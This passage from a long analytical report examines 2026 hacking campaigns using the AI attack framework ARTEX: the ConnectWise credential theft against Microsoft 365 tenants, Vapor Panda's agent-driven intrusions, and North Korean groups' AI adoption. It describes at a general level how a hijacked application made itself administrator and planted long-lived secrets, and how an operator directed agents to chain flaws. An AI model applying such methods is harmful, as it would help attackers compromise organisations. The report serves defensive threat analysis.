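4. Microsoft issues an access token. The program presents it to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs read and change data in Microsoft 365, and copies the firm's mail.

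Anyone who steals the credential can carry out steps 3 and 4 from their own computer. They can enter another customer's tenant just by changing the tenant's name. Huntress therefore warned that the attacker was "not limited to the tenants we have confirmed so far", according to iTnews' *Stolen ConnectWise 'SkyKick' credential exposed Microsoft 365 tenants* (2026).

The accountancy firm could be exposed even with strong passwords. Multi-factor authentication, which asks a person for a second proof such as a code on their phone, doesn't help either. Justin Kohler of the security company SpecterOps points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services* that an application signs in without a user or a phone, so nobody can be asked for the second proof.

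The thief also gets all the permissions that customers had granted to the application. Backup software has to read everything it copies and write it back during a restore. ITPro's *ConnectWise breach* reports that Todyl, another company that monitors MSPs' clients, said the sign-ins gave the attacker the technical ability to read and write mail, files and Teams chats. According to Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies' secrets at risk*, the application could also read and change each customer's directory, which lists its users, groups and applications.

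Microsoft calls this a supply chain attack, in which hackers attack a supplier to reach its customers. ConnectWise says more than 100,000 MSPs use its platform, and each may look after dozens or hundreds of clients. But Cloud Backup is only one of its products, so those numbers don't show how many tenants the credential could open.

The credential is useless in a tenant that has no entry for the application. On 15 October, the attacker also tried to access 16 organisations concerned with policy, national security, trade and critical minerals. Most of them did not use ConnectWise, and the attempts failed.

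### The sign-ins of 15 October

Huntress noticed the attack because the backup application, which normally connects from inside Microsoft's cloud, was signing in from a commercial hosting provider. The sign-ins took place between 06:13 and 08:34 UTC on 15 October and went through customers' tenants in a fixed order, a few seconds apart.

By the evening of 16 October, Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants. By 19 October, it had found almost 1,000 tenants with sign-in activity from the attacker's address, and more than 300 of those sign-ins had succeeded.

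Help Net Security's account of the larger count, almost 1,000 tenants, is inconsistent. It first says the activity came from the attacker's address, then says it came from Microsoft's internal network and that Huntress had not tied it to the same operator. ITPro's account is better evidence because it quotes Huntress directly as linking those tenants to the attacker's address.

Microsoft found that the group controlled the identities of several ConnectWise applications. Early reports had described only one stolen credential. In one burst, the group used four application credentials to sign in more than 200 times in under four minutes. These sign-ins came from the same range of internet addresses as the password spray, which is one reason Microsoft attributes both operations to one group.

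### How the attackers kept their access

In two tenants, Huntress saw the attackers create other ways in that would outlast the stolen credential.

The best-described case took place a few hours before the main sweep. A ConnectWise application for managing Microsoft Teams assigned itself the role of Global Administrator, the most powerful role in a tenant. An application with permission to assign roles can assign this one to itself. Within about five minutes, it had added new secrets to a management tool for MSPs and to Huntress's security software, both applications that the customer already trusted.

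These secrets were valid until 2028. Even if the customer had then switched off every ConnectWise application, the attackers could still have signed in as the management tool or as Huntress, with those applications' permissions. According to iTnews, Huntress found and removed the secret planted in its application.

In both tenants, the application gave itself an administrator role and then added secrets to a small number of other applications. The only difference was which applications received the secrets. Microsoft found comparable changes in multiple customer environments but did not say how many. These included new application credentials and changes to users, groups and administrator roles.

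Huntress also saw ConnectWise applications give themselves administrator roles, mostly for the email system, in about 50 other organisations. This was probably ConnectWise's normal automation, because the technical signature matched the company's own software, but ConnectWise has not confirmed it. Counting every self-assigned role as a break-in would overstate the damage.

### Which numbers belong to which operation

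Much of the confusion about speed comes from Microsoft's post. In one sentence, which The Vanguard USA quotes, Microsoft says Storm-0940 used ARTEX on more than 2,250 tenants at a rate of 2,900 attempts a minute. Later in the post, it gives 2,900 a minute as the peak rate of the password spray, which targeted only eight organisations.

At 2,900 attempts a minute, the group would have tried all 2,250 tenants in about 47 seconds. The recorded burst of application sign-ins ran at a little over 50 a minute. At that rate, 2,250 sign-ins would take about 45 minutes.

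The slower rate also fits Huntress's observations better. Huntress saw a sweep that lasted 141 minutes, with a few seconds between sign-ins. If the attackers tried 2,250 tenants in that time, they tried one about every four seconds. Neither company has said that the sweep covered the whole list.

Many outlets repeated Microsoft's sentence. Business Today's *AI Powered hackers, 2,900 attempts a minute* also counted the 151,000 failures among the application sign-ins. That would mean about 67 failed attempts for each of the 2,250 tenants, but all 151,000 came from the spray against 327 accounts.

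Sources also describe the figure of 2,250 differently. In Microsoft's post, it is the number of tenants that the group tried to enter. The news site CyberScoop quoted Microsoft as saying that the group used ARTEX "to reach" them, which could mean either trying or succeeding. The FBI's alert of 13 November then referred to access to 2,250 tenants. Microsoft also said that most of the targeting failed, so the wording in its post is the most reliable.

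Microsoft's figure of less than three hours to privileged access comes from several successful intrusions in the wider campaign, not from the failed spray. It also doesn't measure how long the attackers needed once they had a working ConnectWise credential, since in the case Huntress described best, the application planted its secrets within about five minutes of becoming an administrator.

The published figures measure different stages of an attack:

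| Stage | Tenants | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone tried to sign in with a ConnectWise credential | More than 2,250 | Microsoft |
| Sign-in activity from the attacker's address | Almost 1,000 | Huntress |
| A sign-in succeeded | More than 300 | Huntress |
| An application made itself administrator and planted secrets | 2 described, "multiple" with similar changes | Huntress, Microsoft |
| Someone took data | None confirmed | – |

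Huntress can count only the tenants it monitors, so 300 is a minimum. About a third of the tenants in its larger count had a successful sign-in. The same share of Microsoft's 2,250 would be about 700, but this is a rough guess because Huntress's customers are mostly smaller businesses and may differ from the rest of the list. Microsoft is better placed to give the true figure because its systems issue the token for each successful sign-in, but CyberScoop noted that Microsoft did not say how many customers were compromised.

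Cybernews reported that the hackers had "compromised over 300 organizations", which is fair if "compromised" means that they got in, but doesn't show that they read anything. Huntress examined only one tenant in detail and found no sign that anyone had opened email or files there. But Microsoft's logs don't record some of the ways applications can read data, so some victims may never find out whether the attackers copied theirs.

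### How much of the work did AI do?

Microsoft says ARTEX sped up the campaign's scanning and reconnaissance, password spraying, and misuse of applications. It also says the group's AI agents signed in to customers' tenants with the stolen credentials. In its view, the campaign shows that agents let attackers "scale their operations exponentially".

Huntress's description sounds more like ordinary automation. The company thought the steady pace and sorted order of the sign-ins pointed to "a script working from a target list". It called the attackers' behaviour inside the two tenants "fast, scripted, and notably indiscriminate".

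Both companies could be right, because ARTEX's agents can write and run scripts. An agent might have written a short program to try each tenant in turn, and Huntress would then have seen only the program running. But a programmer could write the same program in an afternoon, because it only has to repeat the same steps with a credential for each tenant on a list. The speed of the sweep is therefore weak evidence that AI made a difference.

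The password spray is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's description of the agents as capable. ARTEX's planner is designed to try something else after a failed attempt. If it had been using its results, it would have stopped after the lockouts, but the software tried some accounts more than 1,000 times. Either a simple script did the spraying without an agent checking on it, or the agents used their results badly.

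Planting a secret in Huntress's own application was also a strange choice for a spy trying to stay hidden, because it left evidence with a company that looks for break-ins. An experienced operator would probably have chosen differently, which suggests that nobody was reviewing the steps closely. But either an AI agent or a fixed script could have made this mistake.

Agents probably helped more with the reconnaissance. Hundreds of organisations in 14 sectors have different websites, suppliers and weaknesses, and a fixed script handles that variety poorly. ARTEX may also have helped with the intrusions that took under three hours, but Microsoft has not named those victims or described the steps, so outsiders can't compare them with what skilled people achieve without AI.

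There is also no public evidence that AI obtained the ConnectWise credentials, which the rest of the attack depended on. Microsoft says the group first gained unauthorised access to the ConnectWise application and then used ARTEX against the company's customers. However, CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* opens by saying that the group used the AI tool to compromise ConnectWise itself.

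In its list of posts, Microsoft later described the use of ARTEX by Storm-0940 and the five other groups more cautiously, saying that it served to "accelerate their existing workflows". This fits the October attacks, since Storm-0940 was already spraying passwords and adding credentials to trusted applications before it had ARTEX. A group without AI could have used the stolen ConnectWise credentials to get into the same tenants, though perhaps more slowly.

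### The attribution to China

Microsoft "assesses" that Storm-0940 carried out the ConnectWise attack. That word usually refers to a judgment based on evidence that has not been fully published. On 19 October, ConnectWise refused to discuss who was responsible. Two days later, it said that a group aligned with the Chinese state appeared to be behind the attack, partly citing information from Microsoft, so the two companies' attributions are not independent. Huntress, which had much of the best technical evidence, called the attacker unknown in its first warning.

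The choice of targets offers some support. Law firms, think tanks and bodies working on trade and critical minerals hold information that would interest a government, and China is in dispute with the United States over both subjects. Small companies that use the same backup software are less obvious targets for a spy, and the attackers may have entered their tenants only because the credential worked there too. Other governments want the same information, so the targets don't identify China in particular.

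China's embassy in Washington had not responded when Reuters first reported Microsoft's findings, but it later rejected the accusation as a smear. CNA noted that Beijing regularly denies carrying out or condoning data theft by hacking.

### ConnectWise's response

ConnectWise says it discovered the problem on 15 October, the day of the sweep. It published its first advisory on 16 October. At 05:00 UTC on 17 October, almost two days after the sweep began, it shut off Cloud Backup's access to customers' tenants. About eight hours later, it took two connected services, SaaS Security and Cloud Management, offline. In all, it disabled seven application identities and cancelled the shared Cloud Backup credentials.

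ConnectWise reported no successful activity by the attackers in the environments it monitored after the shutdown. But according to Help Net Security, tokens issued before the shutdown could keep working until they expired. ConnectWise also can't see inside its customers' tenants, so it can't tell whether the attackers are still using a secret they planted in one. It published a guide and left each MSP to check its own tenant and those of all its clients.

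While Cloud Backup was offline, customers also could not make new backups or restore old ones with it, so a client hit by ransomware that week could not have used it to recover. ConnectWise said existing backups remained encrypted and separate, with no sign that anyone had accessed them.

On 22 October, the company said it had begun to restore Cloud Backup in phases. Three days later, it was still testing. IBTimes UK reports that the company hoped to start reconnecting MSPs on 26 October, nine days after the shutdown, and to let them restore old backups before it resumed the full service.

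ConnectWise has not explained how the credentials were exposed. It said in October that it was still investigating and had not established whether a flaw in its product contributed. The group might have broken into ConnectWise's own systems, found the credentials where someone had left them by mistake, or obtained them from someone else who had stolen them.

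## What have other Chinese groups done with ARTEX?

Apart from Storm-0940, the best-documented Chinese user of ARTEX is Vapor Panda, an espionage group that CrowdStrike described in a report of 29 October 2026. The group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. Microsoft later named two more Chinese state groups, Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, but there is far less evidence of how they used ARTEX.

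### Vapor Panda's campaign

CrowdStrike first identified Vapor Panda in February 2021, when the group was exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a widely used mail server. CrowdStrike's short profile *Vapor Panda* describes the group as state-sponsored and lists its aims as gathering intelligence and stealing intellectual property. The group's earlier targets included governments, think tanks and energy companies in Europe, North America and Oceania.

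CrowdStrike had not seen the group use AI tools before October 2026. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the range of targets also grew to include the pharmaceutical, semiconductor, nuclear and defence industries. One set of attacks targeted 19 American organisations in those industries and in finance. Others targeted foreign ministries in Latin America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East and, in one European country, also the presidency and the prime minister's office.

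South Korean think tanks and foreign policy organisations were also targets. Adam Meyers, who leads CrowdStrike's work against hacking groups, confirmed that some of those attacks succeeded but did not name the victims, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*.

All the activity CrowdStrike counted came from one ARTEX controller, the server from which an operator directs the agents. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that CrowdStrike linked that controller to servers Vapor Panda uses, though the article calls the group "Vendor Panda" in places. If the group ran other controllers, its total is higher. The campaign was also still active when CrowdStrike published its figures.

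The earlier attacks on South Korean financial institutions were a separate campaign. CrowdStrike attributes them to an "unknown threat actor" on its research page, *Counter Adversary Operations*, and says they ended in data theft. According to iTnews, CrowdStrike thinks one person in China was probably responsible and has not confirmed any link to a state.

### How many organisations did the group get into?

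CrowdStrike has given two very different figures. In its report, it confirmed "post-exploitation activity" (activity after a successful break-in) at nine organisations, where the group installed a backdoor called BloodAlchemy.

CrowdStrike also told CyberScoop that the group had compromised about 140 organisations, roughly 70 percent of its targets. This figure includes both confirmed break-ins and cases where the company had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded.

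Both figures can be correct, since an organisation could be among the 140 but not the nine if the group got in and did nothing more there. It isn't clear from coverage of the figures how many of the 140 are confirmed or how CrowdStrike judged the rest. If the company relied partly on the agents' own records, the total may be too high, because agents can report false successes.

| Organisations | What CrowdStrike counted | What the figure supports |
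|---|---|---|
| More than 200 | Targets of one controller | One ARTEX installation can attack many organisations in 11 days |
| About 140 | Break-ins, either confirmed or judged likely | The group probably got into most of its targets |
| 9 | Confirmed activity after a break-in | The group was able to work inside these networks |
| At least 12 others | Password spraying | The group tried to get in |

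The Vanguard USA's headline says there were 140 targets, but its article correctly says there were more than 200. The article also says the group compromised telecommunications companies in the United States, Belgium and the Philippines, and an interior ministry in the Middle East. It doesn't say whether these are among the nine.

None of the figures measures data theft. A claim that Vapor Panda stole secrets from 140 organisations would therefore go well beyond the evidence.

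### What the operator and the agents each did

CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave the agents orders in Chinese, labeled "human instruction". The operator chose the targets and set the goals, while the language model selected the commands to run, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The operator stepped in when the agents reached a decision point.

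Some of the orders showed that the operator knew how a break-in usually proceeds and what might stop it. The operator told the agents to write web shells and to extract the passwords of domain administrators, who control the Windows accounts across an organisation's network. The operator also told them to list which machines had security software and, in one case, asked for Windows machines without Falcon, CrowdStrike's protection software.

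The agents did most of the detailed work. They tried to enter an organisation through its websites, cloud services, email and remote-access systems at once, and switched to another route when one failed. CrowdStrike concluded that a single operator could probably use more techniques against more targets this way than by hand. That doesn't prove only one person ran the campaign, since several people could have shared the controller.

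#### The Greek government case

The operator could contribute a lot to an attack. The one on a Greek government body began when the operator gave an agent a file exported from the body's mail server in 2022. The file listed users and contained keys for proving their identity. The keys still worked, probably because nobody had replaced them in four years.

The agent used the keys to forge an administrator's pass and read people's email. In one user's sent messages, it found the settings for the body's virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect to the internal network remotely. The attackers got into that network by combining these settings with a VPN key that, according to the operator, came from an email leak in May 2024.

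The operator therefore supplied two essential items, both leaked before ARTEX existed. The agent used the keys and found the missing settings in the email. A skilled person could have done the same, but might not have had time to test old leaked files against hundreds of organisations. If the group held similar files on other targets, that would help explain its high estimated success rate.

Greek media have linked this case to a break-in at the country's foreign ministry. Michalis Bletsas, head of Greece's National Cybersecurity Authority, said on 1 December that a known Chinese group was behind the attack, but did not name it. The attackers reached the ministry's unclassified email system but not its system for classified messages, according to Proto Thema's *Οι Κινέζοι χάκερ Vapor Panda πίσω από την κυνβερνοεπίθεση στο ΥΠΕΞ*.

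Proto Thema names Vapor Panda as the attacker in its headline, based on similarities between the two cases, mainly the access to email and then to an internal network. The link is plausible but unproven, because many espionage attacks follow that pattern and CrowdStrike does not name the Greek body in its report.

#### The pharmaceutical company case

An agent combined two flaws in a pharmaceutical company's systems. The sign-in system accepted a statement of a user's identity without the digital signature that should prove it genuine. The other flaw, in how a server processed incoming files, let the agent reach an internal cloud service that holds information about the server, which can include temporary credentials. From there, the agent escalated its access to an administrator account for the whole company.

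This case is better evidence of the agents' own ability than the Greek one, because the published description mentions no leaked keys from the operator. Neither weakness was much use alone, and the agent had to recognise that one could help it exploit the other. But both were known types of flaw, and experienced penetration testers routinely look for such combinations.

#### Disagreement about the group's skill

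Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence team called the campaign a warning shot from "skids", according to iTnews' summary. The word is hacker slang for people who rely on tools they could not make themselves. He also said there was no evidence yet of hacking without human involvement.

Meyers, by contrast, described Vapor Panda as an already sophisticated group that could now attack hundreds of organisations at once. The group's five-year record and the operator's specific orders support his view. But ARTEX makes a group's skill harder to judge, because an observer who sees only the commands can't easily tell whether they came from a person or a model.

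### Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon

Salt Typhoon has been active for almost a decade and has attacked telecommunications companies, governments, healthcare providers and hotels, TechRadar reports. It usually exploits flaws in network equipment, especially routers, then stays in the network to intercept communications.

The group broke into US telecommunications companies, stole customers' call records, and intercepted the calls and texts of selected people in government and politics. It also got into the systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps, according to Help Net Security. In July 2025, attackers linked to the group used a flaw in a remote-access device to break into a European telecommunications organisation. Darktrace, a British security company, reported that defenders noticed the intrusion before it went further.

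More recent attacks also relied on ordinary weaknesses. Between December 2025 and February 2026, hackers repeatedly broke into an Azerbaijani oil and gas company through the same unpatched mail server, according to *FamousSparrow's Persistent Hold on Azerbaijani Oil & Gas* (2026) by the security company Hive Pro. Hive Pro treats FamousSparrow as another name for Salt Typhoon.

Much less is known about Crystal Typhoon. TechRadar says the group appeared in late 2023 and attacks government networks and critical infrastructure around the world. It gets in through firewalls and other devices at the edge of a network, then installs its own backdoors and captures traffic. TechRadar gives no source for this profile, and Microsoft's public list of group names did not include Crystal Typhoon in April 2026.

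Microsoft has published only a general description of how the six groups use ARTEX. Its description doesn't establish that Salt Typhoon has used ARTEX against a telecommunications company, or that Crystal Typhoon has used it to break into any organisation.

Both groups are known for attacking routers, firewalls and similar devices, while ARTEX mainly attacks websites and APIs. This is only weak evidence of how they use ARTEX, but they may be using it to find additional ways in, such as a telephone company's forgotten customer portal, rather than to replace their usual methods.

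### Is Vapor Panda one of Microsoft's six groups?

No source establishes which Microsoft name, if any, corresponds to Vapor Panda. Each security company groups attacks using its own evidence, so one company's group may cover only part of another's. Microsoft and CrowdStrike have worked together to match their names in more than 80 cases, according to ITPro's *Confused at all the threat group names?* For example, Microsoft's Volt Typhoon is CrowdStrike's Vanguard Panda. Vapor Panda was not on Microsoft's list of matched names in April 2026.

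Salt Typhoon is the most obvious candidate for a match with Vapor Panda. CrowdStrike gives Earth Estries as another name for Vapor Panda, and the security company Trend Micro treats Earth Estries as Salt Typhoon, according to a press report reposted on SoylentNews. Hive Pro also lists the two names together. If these matches were exact, Vapor Panda and Salt Typhoon would be the same group.

However, Microsoft's list matches Salt Typhoon with a different CrowdStrike name, Operator Panda. The most likely explanation is that Earth Estries covers activity that CrowdStrike divides between two groups. Trend Micro has also found Salt Typhoon breaking into organisations and then passing its access to another Chinese group, Flax Typhoon. Such cooperation makes it harder to tell groups apart.

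Microsoft and CrowdStrike have publicly tied three or four Chinese state-linked groups to ARTEX, depending on whether Vapor Panda is one of the groups Microsoft named. CrowdStrike says Vapor Panda's campaign was separate from Storm-0940's. But when Microsoft named Salt Typhoon four weeks later, it may have been referring to some of the same attacks that CrowdStrike had reported.

### Why would spies use a noisy public tool?

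ARTEX is easy to notice, although spies usually want to stay hidden. Some Chinese groups still work hard to avoid detection. In early 2026, a group called Warp Panda exploited a flaw in VMware's server software that kept much of its activity out of the logs, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese hackers used VMware ESX zero-day* (2026).

Noise matters more at some stages of an attack than at others, though. Ward's *China-linked hackers targeting UK infrastructure within days of vulnerabilities being exposed* describes CrowdStrike's finding that Chinese groups often put speed before secrecy when a new flaw becomes public, because they want to get in before the victim fixes it. Some then stay for months or years, and one kept its access for 22 months. A group could use ARTEX for the hurried first stage and quieter tools afterwards. Vapor Panda's use of a separate backdoor and the operator's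 search for machines without Falcon both fit this approach.

Chinese state hackers had also used automated attacks before. On 8 October, agencies from seven countries described hackers linked to the Chinese government who combined automated scanning and networks of hijacked devices with manual work. The hackers also used password spraying and exploited flaws dating back as far as 2014, according to the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026).

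The best-supported reason for using ARTEX is that it could help hackers go after more targets. CrowdStrike expects the software to allow "small teams to quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously", and Vapor Panda's 200 targets in 11 days are consistent with that.

Cost is another likely reason. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that AI may have made the attacks much cheaper, especially if the group ran language models on its own machines. CrowdStrike has not published what the campaign cost. It is also reasonable to infer that the group saved skilled labour, because the agents did work that would otherwise have required more people.

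Free software also saves a group the trouble of developing its own. Adopting ARTEX would be a small change for UAT-7290, a Chinese-linked espionage group that mainly attacks telecommunications companies. The group already combined open-source malware with its own tools. It also appeared to rely on publicly available attack code for known flaws, according to The Hacker News' *China-Linked UAT-7290 Targets Telecoms with Linux Malware and ORB Nodes* (2026).

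The last possible reason is cover, because when spies, criminals and lawful testers all run the same software, investigators who find it on a network learn little about who is behind an attack. The Hacker News' *China-Nexus JadeProx Uses New TriBack Loader in Government and Healthcare Attacks* (2026) reports that the security company Group-IB declined to attribute another Chinese operation to an established group because tools move freely between Chinese-linked groups.

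None of these sources says that a Chinese group chose ARTEX to hide its identity. ARTEX did not protect Vapor Panda, because CrowdStrike still connected the controller with the group's other servers. A group that wanted to stay anonymous by using a public tool would also have to avoid the servers and backdoors that analysts already associate with the group.

Singh reports that a spokesperson for China's embassy in Washington rejected Microsoft's account of the ConnectWise attack and said that China "opposes and fights hacking activities in accordance with the law". The statement came a week before CrowdStrike's report on Vapor Panda and a month before Microsoft named Salt Typhoon and Crystal Typhoon, so it doesn't address the evidence about those groups.

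## What is known about North Korea's use of ARTEX?

Microsoft says that two North Korean groups, Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, have used ARTEX in their operations since late October 2026. Press accounts of Microsoft's posts name no victim and describe no attack in which either group used it. There is therefore much less evidence than for Storm-0940 or Vapor Panda, whose targets researchers have counted.

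### What Microsoft said

Microsoft first made the claim in *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft*, published on 29 October 2026. Bureau of AI says Microsoft had not linked these groups to ARTEX before 25 November, which is therefore wrong for the two North Korean groups.

The November post uses the vague phrase "integrating ARTEX into their tooling". Microsoft's October post made a stronger claim, that it had seen the groups use ARTEX in their operations, according to OKDiario's *Microsoft destapa cómo usan la IA los hackers de Corea del Norte* (2026). But an operation includes preparation, such as scanning for suitable targets, so this doesn't establish that either group broke into anything. *북한 해킹조직, AI로 한국 겨냥 피싱 문서 대량 제작*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, goes further and refers to "actual attacks", but it gives no example.

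Microsoft published the October post within days of first seeing the two groups use ARTEX, so it had little time to learn what they were doing with it. Because Autumn-27 had already withdrawn the original, the groups must have downloaded ARTEX earlier or used someone else's copy.

Microsoft sees the quick uptake as a sign that North Korea will adopt new AI tools as soon as they appear, according to IntelFusions' *North Korea's hackers have woven AI into daily operations* (2026). The dates support this only modestly, because ARTEX had been public for three months and other attackers were using it by August.

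CrowdStrike suspects that a Chinese speaker was behind the ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, so the attacks are not evidence that North Korea uses ARTEX, even though it frequently targets South Korea.

### Onyx Sleet

Other security companies track Onyx Sleet as Andariel, APT45 or Silent Chollima. In July 2024, Microsoft wrote that the group mainly aimed to collect intelligence and focused on defence and energy organisations, mostly in India, South Korea and the United States. Segye Ilbo places it under the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's military intelligence agency.

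Onyx Sleet has also used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Microsoft found that Onyx Sleet shared servers with another North Korean group, Storm-0530, and that both groups developed and used ransomware in late 2021 and 2022.

In July 2024, the US Justice Department announced the indictment of Rim Jong Hyok, an alleged member of Andariel. Prosecutors accused Rim of conspiring to attack American hospitals and other healthcare providers with ransomware and to launder the ransoms. They said the money paid for servers that the group then used to spy on defence companies, technology companies and governments.

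Onyx Sleet was very likely using AI before Microsoft saw it use ARTEX. In August and September 2026, it made more than 100 PDF files to trick South Korean users, each with details specific to the target. IntelFusions reports that Microsoft thinks an AI platform very likely made the files, because their metadata showed that the group had produced dozens at a time within minutes.

### Pearl Sleet

Far less is publicly known about Pearl Sleet. OKDiario reports that Pearl Sleet has probably used Cursor and similar AI coding tools to help write, correct and rewrite code.

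The accounts of Microsoft's posts don't include the group's other names, past attacks or preferred targets. It is also unclear which agency the group works for, because Segye Ilbo's sentence about the Reconnaissance General Bureau could refer to both groups or only to Onyx Sleet.

In its October post, Microsoft rated eight North Korean groups on a four-stage scale of AI use. It put Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet at the third stage, "accelerating", where AI use is spreading quickly through a group's work. Jade Sleet, Coral Sleet and Jasper Sleet had reached the top stage, where AI is part of the daily routine. Microsoft said that people still directed all these operations.

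### Earlier North Korean uses of AI

North Korean hackers have used language models since at least early 2024. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Warns* (2024) describes how Emerald Sleet, also called Kimsuky, used language models to research software flaws, write simple scripts and draft deceptive emails to experts on Korea. OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (2025) reports that the company banned accounts, possibly linked to North Korean groups, that had used AI to research hacking tools and cryptocurrency targets.

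#### False identities

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) focuses on Jasper Sleet and Coral Sleet, which help North Koreans get remote IT jobs at foreign companies under false names. The workers send their salaries to the North Korean government, and some have threatened to release an employer's secrets after losing their jobs.

NDTV's *North Korean Agents Using AI Tools To Trick Western Firms* describes how workers use AI to get and keep jobs. They use it to suggest Western names, put their faces into stolen identity documents and change their accents during interviews. Once hired, they use it to draft emails and write code.

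By October, Microsoft had placed Jade Sleet at the top of its scale, which suggested that its earlier view of which groups would adopt AI first was out of date. Over five days in June, the group had posed as recruiters for three fake companies. In a March podcast from Microsoft (2026), Greg Schlomer, a company analyst, had said that IT workers were freer to experiment because they worked in loosely connected cells, and that more bureaucratic groups focused on intelligence, such as Jade Sleet, probably had less flexibility.

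#### Malware

Coral Sleet has been planting malicious code in private GitHub projects since April 2026. Microsoft thinks the group very likely used an AI coding tool to build its process for doing this.

The security company Expel published stronger evidence about another group, HexagonalRodent, which it links to North Korea. The group offered programmers fake jobs and sent them an infected skills test. In the first three months of 2026, its malware collected data from 26,584 cryptocurrency wallets on 2,726 computers, according to Infobae's *Ocho grupos de hackers de Corea del Norte usan IA para atacar* (2026). The wallets held up to $12 million, though Expel could not confirm how much the group took. The hackers had left their instructions to ChatGPT and Cursor exposed, so Expel could see how they used AI to write the malware.

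#### Models on the hackers' own machines

In August, the South Korean security company Genians reported that Kimsuky had set up programs for running language models on its own machines. Genians found this after months of analysing logs from the servers that controlled one of the group's campaigns, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn North Korean hackers are increasingly using AI*. This setup lets Kimsuky process documents without sending them to an outside AI company, which might notice and close the group's account.

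24tv.ua's *Хакеры из Северной Кореи автоматизировали свои атаки с помощью ИИ* reports that Genians also found software for searching stolen documents, turning speech into text and building AI agents. The agent-building software is the closest known North Korean precedent for ARTEX. It suggests that Kimsuky was preparing to automate attacks, but not that it had already run one with agents.

Microsoft's October scale puts Emerald Sleet, its name for Kimsuky, at only the second stage, "expanding". The two companies may have seen different parts of the group's work. Microsoft could also be underestimating groups that run their own models, because it is less likely to see how they use them.

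### How these uses differ from ARTEX

In most of these cases, AI produces something that a person then uses, such as a CV, a deceptive PDF or malware. Agarwal and Jamodkar (2025), in *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet’s Insider Access Campaign*, point out that Jasper Sleet's operatives pose as job applicants instead of breaking into a company directly, so an employer that hires one gives that person a login.

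ARTEX's agents act on the target's systems themselves, so a person doesn't have to carry the AI's output from one stage to the next.

| Use of AI | What the AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| False job applicants | Writes applications, alters faces and voices | Attend interviews and do the job |
| Deceptive PDFs | Produces many versions quickly | Choose the targets and run the campaign |
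| Malware | Writes and corrects code | Choose where to use it and trick victims into running it |
| Models on Kimsuky's machines | Search and process stolen documents | Steal the documents and decide how to use them |
| ARTEX | Chooses and carries out steps in a break-in | Choose the target, set the goal and intervene when needed |

A group's skill at making false identities or malware with AI is weak evidence of how well it can direct agents during a break-in. However, North Korean groups had already adopted several other AI tools, which makes Microsoft's claim more plausible.

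### What could ARTEX add?

No published case shows what either group does with ARTEX, so its possible benefits have to be inferred from their known methods.

ARTEX most likely gives Onyx Sleet another way to break into companies. A deceptive PDF works only if someone opens it, whereas ARTEX can look for weaknesses in a company's websites without any employee making a mistake. A defence manufacturer might train its staff to avoid suspicious files but forget about an old supplier portal. Agents could check the portals of hundreds of such companies while the group's skilled hackers concentrate on the most valuable ones.

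ARTEX could also help with ransomware, because its agents can look for the administrator access and the ways to move through a network that attackers usually need to lock many machines at once. Published descriptions of its built-in tools don't mention ransomware, so the group would probably have to supply its own.

Another possible reason for North Korea to use ARTEX is a shortage of skilled people. According to Infobae, Marcus Hutchins, who wrote Expel's report, told Wired that North Korea sends many IT workers abroad but that few are highly skilled. Hutchins said AI lets the less skilled ones run effective campaigns. ARTEX could give similar help with break-ins, but Onyx Sleet may need it less than other groups because it was attacking defence companies long before it had the software.

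Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet, like Kimsuky, could also run language models on their own machines, which would let them use ARTEX without depending on an AI company. No source reports that either group does this, and a model small enough to run on modest equipment might choose its steps badly.

ARTEX would add less to attacks that depend on deceiving people. Infobae reports that Microsoft concluded in an October post that AI-assisted attacks still rely on false profiles and job offers. ARTEX's agents are built to test computer systems, not to win a programmer's trust over several weeks. They are also easy to notice, so Onyx Sleet could lose its access to a well-defended target by using them.

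Too little is known about Pearl Sleet's methods to draw many conclusions. It probably uses AI coding tools, which suggests that it could modify ARTEX or write extra tools for it, but many other groups could do the same.

### What would count as evidence of real use?

As evidence for its claim about Onyx Sleet's PDFs, Microsoft gave a number, a period, a group of targets and the metadata that pointed to AI. For its claim about ARTEX, the accounts of Microsoft's posts give only the groups' names and an approximate start date.

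An ARTEX controller on a server that Onyx Sleet already uses would be useful evidence. CrowdStrike linked Vapor Panda to its controller in this way. The dates would have to match, because Microsoft says Onyx Sleet often rents servers or uses cloud systems it has broken into. A rented server may have a different customer a month later, and two groups can break into the same cloud system.

A copy of ARTEX's database recovered from the controller could show whether the agents broke into any systems, though researchers would still have to check any reported successes against the victims' logs. Orders written in Korean would suggest that the operator was North Korean but would not prove it, since South Koreans also write Korean and a hacker could use a translation program.

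A named victim would provide the clearest test of whether North Korean hackers have used ARTEX in an attack. The victim's logs might show the rapid, varied requests typical of ARTEX, followed by malware that researchers have seen only in Onyx Sleet's attacks. The requests would suggest an AI attack framework, and the malware would link its use to Onyx Sleet, but only if investigators could show that both came from the same break-in.

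## Was ARTEX used in the breach of US intelligence agencies, and would that point to China?

Hackers probably used ARTEX in the breach, but the evidence comes from unnamed people, and no US agency has confirmed it. Officials suspect China, and they had become more confident by early December 2026. The use of ARTEX adds little to the case against China, because anyone can get a copy.

### What the hackers got into

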